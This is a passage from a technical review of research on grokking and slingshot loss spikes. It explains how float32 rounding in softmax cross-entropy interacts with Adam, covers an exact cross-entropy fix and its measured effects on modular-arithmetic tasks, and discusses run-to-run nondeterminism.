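$$\sqrt{v} = \sqrt{0.95\,(3 \times 10^{-9})^2 + 0.05\,(1.19 \times 10^{-7})^2} = 2.7 \times 10^{-8}$$

$$\text{step} = 0.001 \times \frac{1.46 \times 10^{-8}}{2.7 \times 10^{-8} + 10^{-8}} \approx 4 \times 10^{-4}.$$

The preprint's formula puts ε inside the square root, which would make the step about $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$. Its answer of $4 \times 10^{-4}$ follows only if ε is outside, as in Adam.

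The estimate matches the measured updates well. In the classifier, the updates averaged about $10^{-5}$ before the spike, then formed two sharp clusters near $\pm 4 \times 10^{-4}$.

The same calculation doesn't explain why the earlier steps were so small. A steady gradient of $3 \times 10^{-9}$ would produce steps of $2.3 \times 10^{-4}$, so most gradients must have been smaller or kept changing sign. This hardly affects the estimate for the spike, because starting from a gradient of $10^{-10}$ still gives a step of $3.3 \times 10^{-4}$.

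One such step in the classifier also seems too small to make the predictions almost random, as they are at a spike. The preprint reports feature vectors about 100 units long. With 512 features, changing every classifier weight by $4 \times 10^{-4}$ can change a logit by at most 0.9, whereas the margins are around 16. Updates to the other layers, or the steps that follow, must cause much of the change in the predictions.

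After the spike, the mean feature vector and the logits shrink back while the weight norm stays roughly level. Hanqing Liu and colleagues suggest that the large step disrupts an alignment between the layers that had amplified the features, but they didn't test this. So the question of why the last layer stops growing after a spike, which Thilak and colleagues listed as open in 2022, is still open.

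### Ways of removing the spikes

To test the mechanism, Hanqing Liu and colleagues changed one part of training at a time, without weight decay.

| Change | Late spikes |
|---|---|
| Loss computed in float64, weights kept in float32 | None |
| Logit gradients adjusted to add up to zero | None |
| Batch normalisation directly before the classifier | None |
| Batch normalisation only in earlier layers | Yes |
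| Layer normalisation directly before the classifier | Yes, and sooner |
| Gap between the largest and smallest logit kept below 100 | Yes |

The first result is the best evidence that rounding in the loss causes these spikes, because the network, optimiser and loss formula stay the same. The last result rules out underflow, a different error in which a number is too small for float32 to store.

The zero-sum adjustment subtracts the average logit gradient from every logit gradient. For logits of 9, −9 and −9, this turns the float32 gradients of 0, $1.52 \times 10^{-8}$ and $1.52 \times 10^{-8}$ into about $-1.02 \times 10^{-8}$, $0.51 \times 10^{-8}$ and $0.51 \times 10^{-8}$. The spikes disappear even though the correct class still gets only a third of its true gradient, so they depend on the gradients not summing to zero.

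Batch normalisation subtracts the mean of each feature over the batch, which removes one half of the feedback loop, but a ReLU after it makes the mean positive again. This explains why Thilak and colleagues still saw slingshots in a convolutional network with batch normalisation. Layer normalisation treats each example separately, so it does not remove the direction that the examples share.

The first spike can occur without Adam. Hanqing Liu and colleagues switched to plain gradient descent after the loss had reached zero, using a learning rate of 100,000 to imitate Adam's magnified steps, and the spike came at about the same epoch as with Adam. The network then diverged permanently, whereas under Adam the step size adjusts and the network recovers. This fits the earlier observation that slingshots can occur with Adam's running averages turned off.

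The preprint also compares slingshots with the edge of stability, the explanation Thilak and colleagues favoured. A network with only 20 hidden units had spikes both early and late in training. Using float64 removed only the late spikes, so both kinds of instability can occur in one run.

A theorem in the preprint is less convincing on this point. It proves that the curvature of cross-entropy tends to zero as the network becomes certain of its answers. But under Adam with the default ε, the stability limit can be as low as 0.00002, so the shrinking curvature could still exceed it for a long time. Rounding also doesn't explain every late spike, since label smoothing, which keeps the network from becoming certain, removed the rounding spikes but introduced others that the preprint attributes to curvature.

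### Growth without a visible spike

Hanqing Liu and colleagues trained four architectures on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds each, and saw slingshots in all 20 runs. The architectures were an MLP, a vision transformer, and the convolutional network VGG11 with and without batch normalisation. Spikes also appeared when they trained on subsets from 200 images up to the full 50,000, processing the whole training set at every step.

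ResNet18, another convolutional network, had no spikes. Its $q$ kept falling quickly, whereas in the other networks $q$ levelled off or fell slowly before a spike. If $q$ falls in proportion to $1/t$, the feedback loop produces only polynomial growth, which may be too slow for a spike. This explanation is consistent with the theory, but the researchers worked it out after seeing the exception.

Training on small batches also prevented visible spikes. In VGG11 with batches of 256 images, about half the examples had a loss of exactly zero after a million steps. The others still produced correct-class gradients, which kept Adam's running averages from becoming too small. The mean feature vector and the logits still grew quickly late in training. Removing either the average class vector or the mean feature vector made the weights grow much more slowly.

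In the preprint's language model, more precision had the opposite effect. After 100,000 steps, the mean logit was 183 with the loss in float32 and 498 with the loss in float64. Hanqing Liu and colleagues attribute this to the uneven frequency of words. Common tokens make the average output vector point in a particular direction, and the features grow in the same direction. Rounding pushes the average output vector and the average feature vector in opposite directions, which partly counteracts the growth.

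Removing the average output vector stabilised the logits in the language model too. This supports the explanation, but it is evidence about the average vector, not rounding. Extra precision can't be a general fix for growing logits.

### Computing cross-entropy without the error

In the standard calculation, the correct answer contributes 1 to the softmax sum and the wrong answers contribute a small number $S$, which rounding can erase.

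The exact cross-entropy in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* never stores $1 + S$. It leaves the largest logit out of the sum and uses two functions that most numerical libraries already have. One, log1p, computes $\log(1+x)$ accurately when $x$ is tiny. The other, expm1, does the same for $e^x - 1$. On an example that the network gets right,

$$\text{loss} = \operatorname{log1p}(S), \qquad \text{correct-class gradient} = \operatorname{expm1}(-\text{loss}).$$

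For logits of 9, −9 and −9, both then have a size of about $3.05 \times 10^{-8}$ instead of zero. The method works without higher precision, even in the 16-bit format bf16.

Exact cross-entropy is mathematically the same as the standard loss, so any difference in training must come from rounding. StableMax is a less clean test of rounding because it also changes the shape of the loss.

Maaz checked the method independently with the same automated search that had exposed the error in PyTorch's softmax. The published code took the logarithm of $S$ first, so when all the other exponentials were exactly zero, its derivatives came out as NaN, the value computers return for an undefined result. This can happen with extreme logits and in the attention layers of a language model, where the first token can attend only to itself. Applying log1p directly to $S$ fixed the problem.

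Barron and colleagues say in an erratum that their experiments used code without this fault, which apparently arose when an AI agent simplified the code for publication. Maaz's tests support the arithmetic but don't replicate the training results.

### What changes on modular arithmetic

Barron and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer without layer normalisation on half the table for addition modulo 31. They trained for 10,000 steps using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. In float32 with the default ε, test accuracy averaged 100 per cent with exact cross-entropy and 94.3 per cent with the standard version. Models trained with the exact version also generalised faster and had no slingshots.

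They repeated the comparison in other number formats and with smaller values of ε, which let the logits grow further. The table gives the average test accuracy over three to five seeds.

| Loss | ε = $10^{-8}$ | ε = $10^{-12}$ | ε = $10^{-16}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, bf16 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| Standard, bf16 | 93.3% | 94.9% | 94.2% |
| Exact, float32 | 100.0% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Standard, float32 | 94.3% | 96.4% | 96.5% |
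| Standard, float64 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.2% |
| Zero-sum adjustment, float32 | 97.9% | 48.9% | 49.3% |

Training with the standard loss had problems at the margin where each format runs out of precision. In bf16 the margin stalled at about 5.5, and in float32 the loss spiked repeatedly at about 16.6. Float64 had no problem until ε was small enough for the margin to reach 36.7. The margin at which problems appear therefore rises with precision, as the rounding explanation predicts. The accuracies alone would be weaker evidence, because their standard deviations for the standard loss in bf16 and float32 were 4 to 8 percentage points.

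Results were similar on addition modulo 113 and on two polynomial tasks modulo 97, with ε set to $10^{-12}$. Exact cross-entropy in float32 matched the standard loss in float64 and reached 100 per cent on every task.

Without weight decay, rounding made a much larger difference. On $a^2 + b^2$ modulo 97, test accuracy reached 61 per cent with the standard loss and then fell to 23 per cent. With the exact loss it reached 85 per cent. Rounding thus accounts for much of the failure, including the later drop in accuracy. But the network reached 100 per cent with weight decay, so something other than rounding also limited its accuracy here.

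### Why the margin settles near log(1/ε)

With weight decay and the exact loss, the logit margin stops growing at a value that depends on ε. For a weight $w$ with a steady gradient $g$, AdamW's push has a strength of $|g|/(|g|+\epsilon)$ and weight decay pulls back with a strength of $\lambda|w|$. The two balance when

$$\frac{|g|}{|g| + \epsilon} = \lambda |w|, \qquad\text{or}\qquad |g| = \epsilon\,\frac{\lambda|w|}{1 - \lambda|w|}.$$

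While the gradient is much larger than ε, the push is close to 1, and with a decay of 1 the weight would have to grow to about 1 to balance it. Weights in these networks are usually much smaller than that, so the push wins and the logits keep growing. Growing logits shrink the gradient, and decay catches up once the gradient is roughly as small as ε. After memorisation the gradient is roughly proportional to $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the margin. Setting $e^{-m} = \epsilon$ gives

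$$m \approx \log\frac{1}{\epsilon}.$$

This leaves out constant factors, such as the length of the features, but a factor of ten changes the margin by only 2.3. The formula predicts margins of 18.4, 27.6 and 36.8 for the three values of ε. Barron and colleagues measured 17.9, 27.4 and 36.8.

With the default ε, the margin would therefore settle at about 18.4, just beyond the float32 cliff at 16.6. That explains how slingshots can occur in networks with strong weight decay, as Nanda and colleagues found in their two-layer transformers. It also contradicts a claim in *Grokking or Glitching?* that weight decay normally keeps the margin below the cliff.

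Raising ε to $10^{-7}$ would lower the predicted margin to 16.1, so a float32 network with weight decay might avoid collapse without a change to the loss. In bf16, the same fix would need an ε above 0.004, which would drastically slow training.

### How much of the delay remains

Fixing the rounding error speeds up generalisation in some runs but doesn't remove the delay. Barron and colleagues give no memorisation or grokking times, so their results don't show how much of the delay rounding causes. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* gives the clearest figures. Its networks held at a high weight norm had no collapsed examples, but they memorised the training set by about step 200 and generalised only at about step 12,000, in both float32 and float64. Rounding also can't affect the start of an ordinary delay, because the margins are still far below the float32 cliff.

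### Whether the spikes help

In the division runs of *Grokking or Glitching?*, test accuracy jumped with each spike and reached 100 per cent after 500,000 training steps. Hanqing Liu and colleagues suggest that each spike moves the network to a different region of the loss, where it can start learning again. They don't discuss the test accuracy of the same network after float64 has removed its spikes, which would be the natural control.

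Barron and colleagues found the opposite. Their networks generalised sooner without spikes, and those with spikes ended with lower test accuracy. They attribute the disagreement to layer normalisation and weight decay, which differ between the experiments.

This is plausible. Weight decay already moves a network away from its memorised solution, so a spike may only interrupt that process. Without decay, the weights of a network with layer normalisation change direction more slowly as they grow, and a sudden large step could offset this slowdown.

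But the explanation seems incomplete. Accuracy on $a^2 + b^2$ fell with the standard loss even without weight decay, so removing decay isn't enough to make spikes useful. Hanqing Liu and colleagues turned layer normalisation off in their main unregularised transformer experiments, so spikes may be useful without it. The task probably matters too.

The zero-sum results suggest another way to reconcile the two findings. At an ε of $10^{-12}$, networks with the standard loss had spikes and averaged 96.4 per cent. Networks with the zero-sum adjustment had no spikes but still lacked most of the correct-class gradient, and they averaged 48.9 per cent. Restoring that gradient raised the average to 99.6 per cent. In this setting, spikes seem to help networks recover from softmax collapse, as Prieto and colleagues had suggested, by shrinking the margin until rounding no longer removes the correct-class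 gradient, but networks do better if they never collapse.

The adjusted networks may have got stuck at 48.9 per cent because they had memorised the training set and learned only that order doesn't matter. With half the table used for training, about 48 per cent of the test pairs appear in the training set in reverse order, so a network that had learned only this much would score about the same.

### Rounding that changes individual runs

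Rounding can also affect whether a particular network generalises, without changing how likely networks are to generalise overall. Computers don't always add numbers in the same order, and in floating-point arithmetic the order can change the result. In float32, adding $2^{-24}$ to 1 twice gives 1, but adding the two copies of $2^{-24}$ together first and then adding their sum to 1 gives $1 + 2^{-23}$.

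Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, tested this with a two-layer transformer of 11,856 parameters, small enough to train hundreds of times. The task was addition modulo 10, and a run counted as a success if test accuracy ever reached 70 per cent. Ootani trained the network from 300 seeds, first with one processor thread and then with four. For each seed, the starting weights, data and batch order were the same in both runs, so only the order of the floating-point additions differed.

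| Comparison | Weight decay | Successes | Seeds with a different outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thread or four | 0.01 | 74 or 81 of 300 | 49 |
| CPU or GPU | 0.1 | 86 or 85 of 100 | 19 |

Changing the number of threads from one to four turned 28 failed seeds into successes and 21 successful seeds into failures. For one seed, the best test accuracy fell from 80 per cent to zero, and for another it rose from 25 to 100 per cent. The difference in the overall success rate was well within chance, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 7 points in favour of four threads to 2 points in favour of one. Going from four threads to 16 changed nothing, because both settings added the numbers in the same order.

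These networks are a poor model of the long delay, since their training accuracy ran only slightly ahead of test accuracy. There are also only 100 possible pairs modulo 10, so a few test answers can decide whether a run counts as a success. In the CPU and GPU comparison, between 8 and 23 seeds flipped, depending on the accuracy threshold.

Even so, the result matters for experiments on precision, because switching from float32 to float64 not only removes a systematic error from the loss but also changes the small rounding errors throughout training, which may be enough to change the outcome of a single run. Ootani at first saw an apparent drop in the success rate from 95 to 45 per cent on a GPU, but the difference disappeared when the same seeds ran on both devices. Barron and colleagues used three to five seeds in their comparisons. Their finding that spikes begin at each format's predicted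 margin is hard to attribute to chance, but differences of a few percentage points in test accuracy need many more runs to confirm.
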